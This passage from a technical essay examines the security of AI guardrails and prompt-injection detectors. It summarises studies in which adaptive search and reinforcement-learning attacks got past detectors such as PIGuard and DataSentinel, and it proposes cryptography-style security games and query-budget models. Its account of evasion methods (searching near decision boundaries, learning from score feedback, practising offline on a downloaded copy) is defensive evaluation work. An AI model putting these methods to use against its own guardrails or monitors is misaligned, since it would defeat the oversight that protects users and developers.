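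The original papers for most of the twelve defences reported attack success rates near zero. The standard attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on every harmful request in the test.

The four detectors are the closest match to the guardrails discussed so far. Three are small open classifiers: one from the company Protect AI, PromptGuard from Meta, and PIGuard. The fourth, Model Armor, is a commercial service from Google. Nasr and colleagues placed each in front of several language models and attacked the combination in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. An attack counted only if the agent actually carried out the attacker's task, so these were full bypasses. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent,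 they found:

| Detector | Success of standard attack | Success of search attack | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded. The figures for Protect AI also leave out some tasks that the attacker could not complete because the detector had removed the secret the attacker wanted, mistaking it for an attack.

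PromptGuard and Model Armor did little even against the standard attack, so their adaptive results are unsurprising. PIGuard shows the effect of adaptation more clearly. It stopped every standard attack, so a developer who had run only that test could have reported a perfect score, but the search attack succeeded in 71% of scenarios.

That is still the best result of the four, but it may be partly because PIGuard blocks too much. The agent completed only 39% of its users' tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without any detector. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether PIGuard would remain as resistant if it were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate. One reason to doubt it is that PIGuard missed nearly all the unadapted AgentDojo injections at a 1% false positive rate in *Passing the Test You Trained On*.

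The results also depended on the agent. With GPT-5 Mini, the standard attack never succeeded, with or without a detector, so a static evaluation would have given a perfect score even to a detector that did nothing. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a detector, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. PromptGuard made no difference. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these figures.

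As a group, people did better than the automated search attack. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

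The contest also shows that an attack success rate depends heavily on what is counted. Nasr and colleagues calculated the share of all submissions that worked. With PromptGuard, this share was higher than without a defence for five of the six models in the challenge. For one Gemini model, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The detector can hardly have helped the attackers. More likely, participants put different amounts of effort into different challenges, and prizes for the shortest successful injection encouraged them to resubmit variations of whatever already worked.

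### DataSentinel

DataSentinel, one of the two defences with a hidden test, failed even though its designers had prepared for adaptive attackers, so static tests cannot explain why. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older method for detecting injections. Before an agent reads a document, a separate language model receives the document with an instruction to ignore it and repeat a secret key. If the model does not repeat the key, the document probably contains instructions that distracted the model, and the detector flags it. Unusually, a more easily misled model makes a better detector, because even a subtle injection will stop it from repeating the key.

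Liu and colleagues trained the detection model to be vulnerable in this way, using a game like the one in adversarial training. In each round, a simulated attacker optimised injections to both escape detection and control the agent, and the researchers then adjusted the detection model to catch them. They assumed that the attacker knows the weights of both models and the wording of the test. Only the key, a random string, is secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

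Liu and colleagues tested the DataSentinel detector on seven kinds of task with nine existing attacks. They reported a false positive rate close to 0, and a miss rate that was close to 0 for several attacks and at most 7% for the rest. They also reported that DataSentinel was highly effective against three attacks they had adapted to it when the injected task differed from the user's task, but less effective when the two tasks were the same.

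Nasr and colleagues chose two of the seven tasks, spam detection and sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), and used reinforcement learning to make the agent do one when the user had asked for the other. Their attack evaded the detector in every case, and the agent then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have without the defence. Since the two tasks are different, this result meets the conditions Liu and colleagues set for their claim. The attacker's scores depended partly on the detection model's internal probabilities, but their threat model allows that too.

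Training against an adapting attacker helped with images but failed for DataSentinel, probably in part because its simulated attacker was weaker. On images, gradients reliably lead to something close to the worst permitted change, so the classifier is trained against nearly the strongest attack of that kind. DataSentinel's simulated attacker also relied on gradients, but these work poorly on text, so the detector may never have been trained against an attack as strong as the later one. Tramèr and colleagues had seen the same problem with images, where several defences that trained against weak attacks ended up less robust than plain adversarial training.

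Attackers did not need to learn DataSentinel's secret key to evade the detector. With a sound cipher, no known way to read the message is much easier than finding the key, but DataSentinel's key does not make it similarly hard to write an injection that passes the key test.

### What follows from the record

Across the four studies, attackers got around 42 of 44 defences at least in part. Each successful attack refutes a claim about one system, so the studies do not prove that every detector is breakable. A general claim would also have to account for false positives, because a detector that blocks everything cannot be evaded but is useless. Florian Tramèr, one of the attackers, later proved that anyone with a robust detector of adversarial images could build a robust classifier from it, though an extremely slow one. This suggests that robust detection is not an easy alternative to robust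 classification, but it does not rule out a robust detector.

The 44 are not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because in most of their scenarios an injection could not have changed the plan. Those systems are not classifiers, and they suit only some tasks. More importantly for guardrails, all four stand-alone detectors in the study screen for prompt injection, and the three open ones are small. None of the twelve is a large classifier that reads whole conversations to stop jailbreaks, as Constitutional Classifiers does, so the 90% figures are weak evidence of how such a classifier would perform.

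Designers' tests of their own defences are unreliable evidence of robustness. Dozens of times, designers have found their defences robust and been wrong, even after a serious effort to adapt the attack. An outsider who wants to publish a successful attack has more reason to keep trying than a designer who has spent a year on a defence that seems to hold. So when the developer of a new detector reports that adaptive attacks failed, it is sensible to start by assuming that a determined outsider will do better.

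The lessons from attacks on image classifiers need some adjustment before they apply to text. Text attackers have more freedom because they can write an injection in any words, while image attackers may make only tiny changes to a given picture. Text defenders therefore have no limit ε on the size of changes to train against. But text attackers also have a harder goal, since they must get the model to do something harmful as well as fool the classifier, while image attackers need only a wrong label. Automated search is also weaker on text, which is why human attackers still outperform it.

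This last difference makes a failed attack on a text guardrail less reassuring than a failed attack on an image classifier. When a well-understood gradient attack fails against a simple, adversarially trained image classifier, researchers can reasonably think that few better attacks remain. They have no text attack they can rely on in this way. It is also harder to judge whether an attack on text has succeeded. Nasr and colleagues found that their automated attackers sometimes raised their scores without achieving the attack's goal, and that the classifiers researchers use to judge harmful answers can themselves be fooled, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

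They still regard detectors as a useful but limited part of a broader defence, because a detector is easy to add to an existing system and blocks unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the four detectors raised the median number of queries before the first successful attack from 13 to between 21 and 46. That may be enough to discourage someone typing attempts by hand, but it would add little work for an attacker using a script.

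## Stating the claim as a security game

Nasr and colleagues could refute the claim for DataSentinel because its designers had specified what the attacker knew and which tasks the claim covered. Many guardrail developers specify less, so if a critic beats a guardrail after 50,000 attempts, the developer can reply that no real attacker would make so many, or that the answer the critic got was not really harmful. Cryptographers prevent such disputes by first defining a security game, a written procedure that fixes what the attacker may see and do and what counts as winning.

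### Telling two encrypted messages apart

A cipher should stop an eavesdropper from reading messages, but that requirement is too weak on its own. A cipher could hide almost everything in a message and still reveal whether it says "buy" or "sell". Cryptographers therefore require that an attacker cannot tell two encrypted messages apart, even after choosing both. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, compared four games that make this precise. One of them goes as follows:

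1. A referee, called the challenger, draws a secret key at random.
2. The attacker sends messages to the challenger, who encrypts them and returns the results.
3. The attacker submits two new messages of equal length. The challenger flips a coin to choose one of them, encrypts it and returns the result.
4. The attacker may request more encryptions, and then guesses which of the two messages the challenger chose.

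A blind guess is right half the time, so an attacker who wins half the games has achieved nothing. The attacker's advantage measures success above this baseline:

Adv(A) = Pr[ A says "second" when it was the second ] − Pr[ A says "second" when it was the first ]

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. An attacker who is right 75% of the time in both cases has an advantage of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

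A cipher that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext fails this game. The attacker can request an encryption of "buy" in step 2, submit "buy" and "sell!" padded to equal length in step 3, and check whether the ciphertext from step 2 comes back. The attacker wins every time without learning anything about the key.

Cryptographers have used definitions like this since Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced them in 1982. Before then, the only reason to trust a cipher was that smart people had failed to break it (Rogaway, 2004, *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*), and guardrails are in much the same position today.

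No cipher of this kind can resist an attacker with unlimited time, who can simply try every key. The approach called concrete security deals with this by putting numbers on the attacker's resources. The two most important are the running time t and the number of queries q, which here are requests for encryption. The claim then takes this form:

no attacker with running time t and at most q queries has an advantage above ε

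Bellare and colleagues count queries separately from running time because an attacker can usually add computing power more easily than it can get more encryptions from the victim.

An older approach uses a security parameter n, such as the key length. A cipher counts as secure if every polynomial-time attacker's advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as n grows. Concrete security has no such cut-off, and Rogaway lets a scheme's users decide whether a given ε is small enough. Concrete security is the better model for guardrails because a developer can report an ε of 0.2 without having to call the system secure or insecure.

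### The same game for a guardrail

The guardrail version needs a harm predicate φ, a rule that returns 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for any other.

1. The challenger fixes the guardrail G, including its threshold, the model M behind it and the harm predicate φ.
2. The attacker A receives the stated access, for example the design of G but not its weights.
3. A computes for at most time t and submits at most q inputs, choosing each one after seeing the system's response to the last.
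4. A wins if, for at least one input x, G lets the exchange through and the model's answer y gives φ(x, y) = 1.

A win is therefore a bypass. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, uses the same two-part condition. For prompt injection, the challenger also fixes the user's task, A writes only the web page or file that the agent reads, and φ checks whether the agent did what A wanted.

There is no coin to guess in this game, so the simplest baseline is zero and A's advantage is just the probability of winning. But a guardrail that blocks everything would then have a perfect ε of 0. To exclude it, the claim needs a second condition. Let H be a stated source of harmless requests, such as a month of ordinary traffic. The condition is

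Pr[ G blocks x, where x is a random request from H ] ≤ f

The claim then consists of four numbers, (t, q, ε, f), together with G, M, φ, H and the attacker's access. The bound imagined earlier for the example detector has t = one year, q = 10,000 and ε = one in a million, and we estimate f = 0.5% from the detector's test set.

The developer can check f with ordinary statistics. The detector blocked 50 of 10,000 harmless exchanges, which gives a 95% interval from 0.38% to 0.66%, so a careful developer would write 0.7% instead of 0.5%. No similar calculation gives ε, because ε has to hold for the best attacker within the limits rather than the average one.

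### Different ways to win

In step 4, the attacker wins with any single bypass. This is the easiest goal for the attacker, so a security claim against it is the strongest a developer can make, though it may be stricter than the developer needs. Because φ returns only yes or no, a slightly harmful answer counts as much as a complete weapon design unless the developer adds a severity scale.

A claim about universal jailbreaks needs a different game. A submits a technique for rewriting requests, and the challenger applies it to, say, 20 harmful requests that A has not seen. A wins if at least 15 of them get through and produce harmful answers. Anyone who can do this can also find a single bypass with a few more queries, but someone with separate bypasses for three particular requests may have nothing that works on a fourth. Sharma and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak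 in their contest, but participants may still have gotten some harmful answers. The numbers 15 and 20 are part of the claim, since a guardrail might withstand this game and fail one that required only 5 successes.

In the direct counterpart of the encryption game, the challenger flips a coin and shows the guardrail either an attack or a harmless input, and the guardrail guesses which it is. The guardrail's advantage is its detection rate minus its false positive rate, which is 0.99 − 0.005 = 0.985 for the example detector on the test set. With a fixed set of attacks, this game therefore yields only another benchmark score.

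Even if the attacker writes the attacks, winning the game is different from finding a bypass. An attacker who could write attacks that no efficient program can tell from harmless text would defeat every efficient guardrail that reads only that text. A bypass only has to score below one guardrail's threshold, and it may look very odd to a human reader.

Even a cipher can look nearly safe in one game and broken in another. Bellare and colleagues constructed a cipher that has a 1-in-q chance of sending each message unencrypted. In the game described above, only the encryption in step 3 matters, so the flaw adds at most 1/q to the attacker's advantage. In another of their games, the attacker submits a pair of messages with every query, and the challenger encrypts either the first message of every pair or the second. A single unencrypted message reveals which, so the attacker's advantage over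 q queries is at least 0.632. With q = 1,000, the flaw gives the attacker an advantage of about 0.1% in the first game and 63% in the second. Two developers could disagree just as widely about a guardrail that fails once in 1,000 attempts if one measured the fraction of attempts that succeed and the other measured the fraction of attackers who succeed.

### The definitions of Villa and colleagues

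*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) proposes games that cover chatbots, classifiers and agents. It describes each system as a learning phase, which produces a model from data, and an inference phase, which turns a prompt and a context into a result. The context includes the developer's instructions and anything the system has retrieved from documents or tools. A predicate decides whether the combination of prompt, context and result is acceptable, which means correct, useful and harmless. The paper calls this predicate φ, but we call it α to avoid confusion, because it returns 1 for good results instead of harmful ones.

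In the completeness game, no attacker interferes with the system. The system first learns its model. An algorithm B that has not seen the model then picks a prompt and a context, and the system produces a result. The system is p-complete if, for every efficient B, α accepts the result with probability at least p. This condition serves the same purpose as f, because a useless system that refuses everything fails it.

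In the security game, an attacker chooses the prompt and tries to get a result that α rejects. Four flags set the attacker's other powers:

| Flag | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|
| see_model | See the model that comes out of training |
| inject_learn | Replace training data |
| inject_infer | Choose the context |
| black_box | Query the finished model before choosing the final prompt |

A user who attacks a chatbot through its ordinary interface has the black_box flag, and one who has downloaded the weights has the see_model flag. No flag covers partial access, such as seeing a guardrail's scores but not its weights. A separate rule cancels trivial wins, so an attacker who trains the model to output that elephants can fly should get no credit when the model later does so.

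Villa and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as

Adv = Pr[ attacker wins ] − (1 − p)

If a system is 97% complete and an attacker gets unacceptable results 10% of the time, the advantage is 7 percentage points. This is meant to exclude mistakes the system would make anyway. However, B can be any efficient algorithm, including one that copies jailbreaks from the internet. A system that falls for some public jailbreak 60% of the time is therefore at most 40% complete. An attacker who reuses that jailbreak has no advantage, so a small ε is reassuring only if p is high.

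Alpay and Alpay (2026) use a baseline without this problem in *AgentSecBench*. They run an agent on a document that contains an injection and on a matching harmless document, then subtract the violation rate on the harmless document from the rate on the one with the injection.

The definitions also let a designer split α into parts, for instance α₁ for harmlessness and α₂ for helpfulness. A "creative" system writes answers that should satisfy α₂, and a "boring" one accepts or rejects them according to α₁. The boring system is in effect a guardrail. Suppose that the guardrail is p₁-complete with attackers' advantage at most ε₁, and the creative system is p₂-complete with advantage at most ε₂. The soundness theorem then gives, for the two together,

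p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

Pr[ attacker wins ] ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂)

If both parts are 99% complete and an attacker's advantage against each is at most 1%, the combination is at least 98% complete and an attacker wins against it at most 4% of the time. The proof turns an attacker on the combination into an attacker on either part by simulating the other part. The next step is that whenever the combination fails, at least one part has failed.

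That last step assumes that an empty result is acceptable whenever the guardrail was right to block. Otherwise, one could pair a perfect guardrail with a creative system whose answers are always helpful and always harmful. Users would never get an answer, even though both parts met their own standards.

The theorem is useful because a developer can analyse the guardrail and the model separately and add up the results. It does not help establish ε₁, the number a guardrail developer most needs. The definitions also allow any polynomial-time attacker, with no explicit t or q, so a developer would have to add those limits to make a claim about a particular product.

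### Deciding whether the attacker has won

In the encryption game, the challenger compares the attacker's guess with the coin flip, but no check that simple exists for harm. Villa and colleagues state that their predicate cannot be implemented, and the difficulty of judging usefulness is enough to show why. For example, if a user asks an assistant about the next meeting, "the one after your current meeting" is correct but useless.

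In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts judged 100 exchanges, about half of them jailbreaks, and reached 95% agreement. That is high enough to support a claim that attackers succeed less than half the time, but far too low for a claim of one in a million, because disputes about φ would be far more common than the successes that claim allows. Attackers may also produce a larger share of disputed cases than a random sample contains, since borderline answers are easier to get past a guardrail.

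Studies with thousands of attempts usually rely on automated judges, which can disagree widely. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested a classifier built for the task and three general chat models. The classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. The chat models had similar precision, between 81% and 94%, but the share of harmful responses they flagged ranged from 6% to 65%. The same set of responses could therefore give a very high or very low attack success rate, depending on the judge. When Gao added harmless framing around the unchanged harmful text, each chat model reversed its verdict at least 57% of the time.

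*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on more than 6,000 responses from language models under attack. For one judge and one model, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where random guessing would give 0.5. The sample contains only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so it includes few easy refusals and makes the judges look worse than they would on all responses. But an attack success rate counts only flagged responses. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. That attack tries a great many variations, so the judge had many chances to make a mistake.

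A better judge is not a simple solution, because if it were fast and cheap enough, the developer could deploy it as the guardrail instead of the weaker one under test. Judges still have an easier task than guardrails in one respect, since a judge in a test has access to the attacker's goal.

Prompt injection allows more exact rules for deciding when the attacker wins. Alpay and Alpay plant a marker, such as a made-up secret or the name of a forbidden action, and the attacker wins if a text search finds it in the agent's output. The search misses paraphrased secrets and harmful actions without a marker, so they conclude that a violation proves the agent is insecure, but finding none does not show that it is secure. They tried this only on two very small models.

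*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent with a reference agent by how much more an injection can make the first one leak, which avoids having to define harm. The definitions and proofs are machine-checked. The method requires the agent to fix a plan before reading untrusted text, so it does not apply to agents whose model chooses every action as it goes.

For jailbreaks, harmless and harmful requests also overlap. A nurse and someone planning an attack could ask the same question, word for word, about how a disease spreads. If φ depends only on the text, it gives both exchanges the same label, and if that label is "harmful", blocking the nurse doesn't count as a false positive. If φ also depends on the person's purpose, it uses information the guardrail doesn't have. Suppose 1% of harmless requests are identical to requests that φ would mark as harmful if an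 attacker sent them. The guardrail can block them all, which makes f at least 1%, or let some through, which gives attackers a way to win. A cipher doesn't face this trade-off because only the intended reader has the key.

### No dial for ε and no test of every attacker

A cipher's user can reduce ε by a known amount by lengthening the key. An attacker who tries 2⁸⁰ keys has a chance of about one in 280 trillion of finding a 128-bit key, and each additional bit halves that chance. A guardrail's developer has no equivalent method. A larger classifier or more training data may help, but nobody can say in advance how much either will help against the best attack. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises f.

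A guardrail can have a concrete security claim without having a natural security parameter. Rogaway points out that blockciphers, the building blocks of most practical encryption, rarely have such a parameter either, and that concrete security suits them for this reason. A developer can state one ε for one guardrail without knowing how to halve it, but justifying that ε is difficult.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) applies a security parameter, a concept from cryptography, to a system that generates text with a group of models, some of which may be unsafe. Its guarantee depends on how many of the models are safe. The experiments assume that just over half are, which the paper acknowledges does not reflect the actual number. If that assumption were wrong, a larger security parameter would provide little assurance.

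Taken literally, the words "no attacker" make the claim false for any small ε if the guardrail has even one reliable bypass, including one that nobody has discovered. A very short program that prints the bypass would win the game with one query and almost no computing time. That program counts as an attacker even though no one knows how to write it.

Rogaway (2007) discusses the same problem for hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint, in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*. There are more possible inputs than fingerprints, so at least two inputs must share a fingerprint, and some short program prints that pair. When cryptographers call a hash function collision-resistant, they mean that nobody knows such a program. A cipher avoids the problem because the challenger draws a new key in every game, so a program with one key written into it will almost always have the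 wrong key. Villa and colleagues similarly have the system train a new model in each game, but their claim then concerns the training procedure, while customers use one particular set of weights.

Rogaway's solution is to prove theorems that give an explicit procedure for turning any attack on a larger system into a collision in the hash function. Anyone who broke the system would also know how to find a collision. A guardrail developer could do the same only with a suitable hard problem in place of the hash function.

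Herley (2016) observes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that, without a proof, experiments can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Similarly, events can reveal that a developer has underestimated attackers, but not that the developer has overestimated them. For example, a successful attack with 20,000 queries would disprove the assumption that attackers cannot make more than 10,000, but nothing could disprove the assumption that attackers have the weights, even if they never get them. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle accept the drawbacks of overestimating attackers because underestimating them is worse.

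### What the game is still good for

Rogaway argues that definitions are valuable even without theorems, and blames much unproductive debate in cryptography on the lack of them. Suppose two companies both advertise guardrails that are "robust to adaptive attacks". One means that users who see only decisions and make at most 100 queries will probably not find a universal jailbreak, with f = 0.1%. The other means that attackers who have the weights and make at most 10,000 queries will probably not find even a single bypass, with f = 3%. The second company promises much more protection against attackers, but its guardrail would block thirty times as many harmless requests. Neither claim implies the other, and a customer could not learn any of this from the advertisements.

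If two claims cover the same model, harm predicate and harmless traffic, one is at least as strong as the other when it allows the attacker at least as much time, as many queries, as much access and as easy a goal, and its ε and f are no larger. If each claim is stronger in some of these respects, neither is stronger overall, and the buyer has to decide which respects matter more.

Writing out the claim also shows what it leaves unspecified. DataSentinel, for example, gives no limits on the attacker's time or queries. A cryptographer would read its claim as covering attackers with unlimited resources, which was probably not intended. A developer who has to fill in q must at least decide which attackers the claim covers.

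Published attacks give lower bounds on ε. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues beat PIGuard in 71% of scenarios with at most 800 queries in each. Any claim about PIGuard in those scenarios with q = 800 therefore needs an ε of at least about 0.71 if it covers attackers who see the detector's scores and have similar computing power. A better attack could raise that bound, and nobody has proved an upper bound below 1.

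## Query budgets and repeated attempts

An attacker with up to 800 queries per scenario beat PIGuard in 71% of scenarios. The attacker would have done much worse with a single query, so a success rate ε means little without the query budget q. How quickly ε rises with q depends on how hard the attacker's goals are and how much the attacker learns from each failed attempt. Stating q is useful only if someone can enforce that limit.

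### Independent attempts

Suppose that every attempt produces a bypass with probability p and that the attacker learns nothing from failures. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so q independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^q. The attacker's chance of at least one bypass is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^q

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 459. When p·q is far below 1, the chance of at least one success in q attempts is roughly p·q. The example detector's hypothetical bound allowed 10,000 attempts and a one-in-a-million chance that any would succeed, which requires a p of at most one in ten billion. Confirming such a rate by random testing would take about 30 billion attacks without a single bypass.

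*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that the judge's mistakes compound in the same way. If a judge wrongly labels 0.5% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 99% of goals after 1,000 attempts at each.

Cryptographers face the same arithmetic but can make p as small as they like. An authentication tag is a short code that the sender of a message computes from the message and a secret key, so that the receiver can detect forgeries. An attacker without the key can still guess. Dworkin (2005), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, puts the chance that a random guess is valid at 1 in 2ⁿ for a tag of n bits. With a 128-bit tag, q guesses succeed with probability of about q/2¹²⁸, so even a trillion guesses have a chance of about 3 in 10²⁷. As with a cipher's key, each added bit halves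 the chance. Dworkin also gives a rule for choosing the length:

n ≥ log₂( wrong guesses allowed / acceptable risk )

If the system retires a key after 1,024 wrong guesses, and its users can accept a one-in-a-million risk of a forgery, a 30-bit authentication tag is long enough. NIST (2025) has proposed requiring at least 32 bits and generally recommending at least 64.

Lowering a guardrail's threshold is a far less efficient way to reduce p than lengthening a tag, because it also blocks more harmless exchanges. Suppose the example detector, with its 1% miss rate and 0.5% false positive rate, gives attacks and harmless exchanges scores that follow two bell curves of equal width. Halving the miss rate would then double the false positive rate to 1%. Cutting the miss rate to one in 100,000 would mean blocking 26% of harmless exchanges, whereas a tag gets the same thousandfold improvement from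 ten extra bits. Real scores can be worse than this, as with the harmless prompts in *PIDS-Bench* that scored as high as real attacks.

### When some goals are harder than others

The calculation so far gives every harmful goal the same p. In practice, a system may give in to one request on the third try and refuse another thousands of times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let p vary between goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Averaging (1 − p)^q over this distribution gives the share of goals that still hold after q attempts at each:

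Γ(a + b)·Γ(b + q) / ( Γ(b)·Γ(a + b + q) ) ≈ C / q^a

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C depends only on a and b. With a = 0.3 and b = 30, the average p is still about 1%, but p varies widely between goals. It is below 0.25% for half of them, below about 0.0011% for one in ten, and above 5% for about one in 25.

| Attempts at each goal | Goals still holding if p is always 1% | Goals still holding if p follows Beta(0.3, 30) |
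|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 34% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 17% |

In the last column, the share of goals not achieved roughly halves each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than the exponential in the middle column. It arises because an attacker who makes q attempts at each goal achieves nearly all goals with a p well above 1/q and hardly any with a p well below it. The share not achieved is therefore roughly the share of goals with a p below 1/q, which in this distribution halves with each tenfold drop in 1/q. Achieving 99% of the goals would take about 140 million attempts at each, compared with 459 when all are equally hard.

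Variation in difficulty across goals helps the defender only against an attacker who needs a particular goal. An attacker who will accept any bypass can try the easy goals, and if each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, 90 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one bypass. A developer who reports that a third of goals remained unachieved after 1,000 attempts has therefore shown little about how well the guardrail resists such an attacker.

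Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, investigated why earlier experiments found power laws, both for models solving maths problems and for attackers jailbreaking models. They found the exponential that the simple formula predicts on each individual problem or harmful prompt. They then proved, under mild conditions, that the average follows a power law if and only if the distribution of p has enough weight near zero, with a density that itself follows a power law there. This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an average that fell faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every prompt within the budget, so no extremely hard prompts slowed the fall.

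Researchers disagree about whether the power law holds at large budgets. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, attacked five open models with up to 10,000 random variations of each prompt and found that the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows. A log-normal distribution of difficulty, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, fitted better. It contains fewer extremely hard goals than a Beta distribution, so a developer who extrapolates a power law from a small test to large budgets is likely to underestimate how many goals attackers will eventually achieve.

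Automated attacks that refine their prompts also tend to succeed early or not at all. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that one such attack succeeded 477 times against Fable 5, with 247 of those successes at the first step. One would expect this pattern if some goals were much easier than others.

### Forecasting from small samples

A developer who can run only 100 attempts per goal may want to estimate the success rate after 1,000. Feng and colleagues do this by fitting a Beta distribution to all the goals together. A simpler method estimates each goal's p from its own 100 attempts and inserts it into the formula, but it predicts no chance of success for any goal on which all 100 attempts failed. Feng and colleagues tested both methods with three attacks, two models and two judges on 159 harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, the Beta method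 predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a prompt did worse than a specially trained attack at the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The fitted a and b describe one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so a developer can't apply them to another product.

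Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed a related problem. A company may test a model on a thousand prompts and then receive billions, among them some far more effective than any in the test. They forecast how effective the worst one will be:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the chance that one answer to it contains the harmful content. This chance can be tiny but still measurable when no sampled answer was harmful.
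2. Take the ten prompts with the highest chances and convert each chance p to −log(−log p).
3. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that these converted figures should lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Fit the line and extend it.

In tests with requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings tested, it was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the converted figures.

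A factor of ten is a wide margin for a security claim, but the forecast takes few resources and can help a developer anticipate failures that no test has yet produced. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most a thousand times as large as the evaluation, with later prompts drawn from the same source as the test prompts. They note that real adversaries may adapt their queries. A good forecast therefore estimates how often one known attack will succeed at a larger q, which is only a lower bound on the ε that covers every attacker.

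These studies mostly measured models' own refusals, and a guardrail may behave differently. Many guardrails always give the same text the same score, so resubmitting a blocked prompt achieves nothing. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a result for N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts are genuinely different, and recommends reporting how many of the responses were distinct. If a classifier blocks a whole topic however the attacker words it, 1,000 rewordings may be little more likely to succeed than one, and a formula that assumes independent attempts will overstate the attacker's chances.

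### What each attempt teaches

The formula understates the attacker's chances when failed attempts help the attacker choose later ones. A wrong guess at an authentication tag only rules out one of 2¹²⁸ possibilities, but an attacker who sees a blocked prompt score slightly lower than the previous one learns which changes lower the score.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured the value of this feedback in bits, the unit in which a fair coin flip carries 1. If each reply leaks I bits about the property the attacker wants to learn, and the attacker accepts a failure probability of δ, they state that the attack needs at least

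log₂(1/δ) / I

queries. This cannot be exactly right as a lower bound. If a single reply revealed a yes-or-no property with certainty, it would leak one bit and the attacker would need one query, however small δ was. The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. In attacks on seven language models, attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. They needed about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities the model gave to its words, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. For attacks that adapted to the replies, doubling the leaked information roughly halved the number of queries. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed instruction gained little from it.

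A verdict of "blocked" or "allowed" carries at most one bit of information, and only when both verdicts are equally likely. If a guardrail blocks 99% of an attacker's prompts, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average. An attacker can learn more per query by choosing prompts close to the decision boundary, where either verdict is likely, which is why attackers who see only verdicts search there.

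Some defences still return scores but distort them to mislead attackers, leaving the label unchanged. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, examined an earlier defence of this kind for image classifiers. Its accuracy was 61.7% under a standard attack and 41.5% under one adapted to the distortion. They propose a replacement that held up better in their own tests. Neither defence helps against an attacker who uses only the label, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge for theirs. Withholding scores from users is simpler and at least as good, and a guardrail rarely has a reason to show them.

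A service can't easily withhold the guardrail's decision also, because an attacker who receives the harmful answer can tell that the attempt worked. Withholding all feedback is realistic mainly for planted prompt injections, and attackers can test these elsewhere.

### Practising on a copy

The budget q counts only queries to the deployed system. Computation on the attacker's own machine counts toward the running time t, which the developer cannot limit. If the guardrail is available for download, an attacker can run a million attempts against it offline and submit only a prompt that passed. Limiting the attacker to 100 online queries, or even one, then does little to protect the guardrail. The model behind it may still be private, so the attacker may need a few online queries to find a prompt that also gets a harmful answer.

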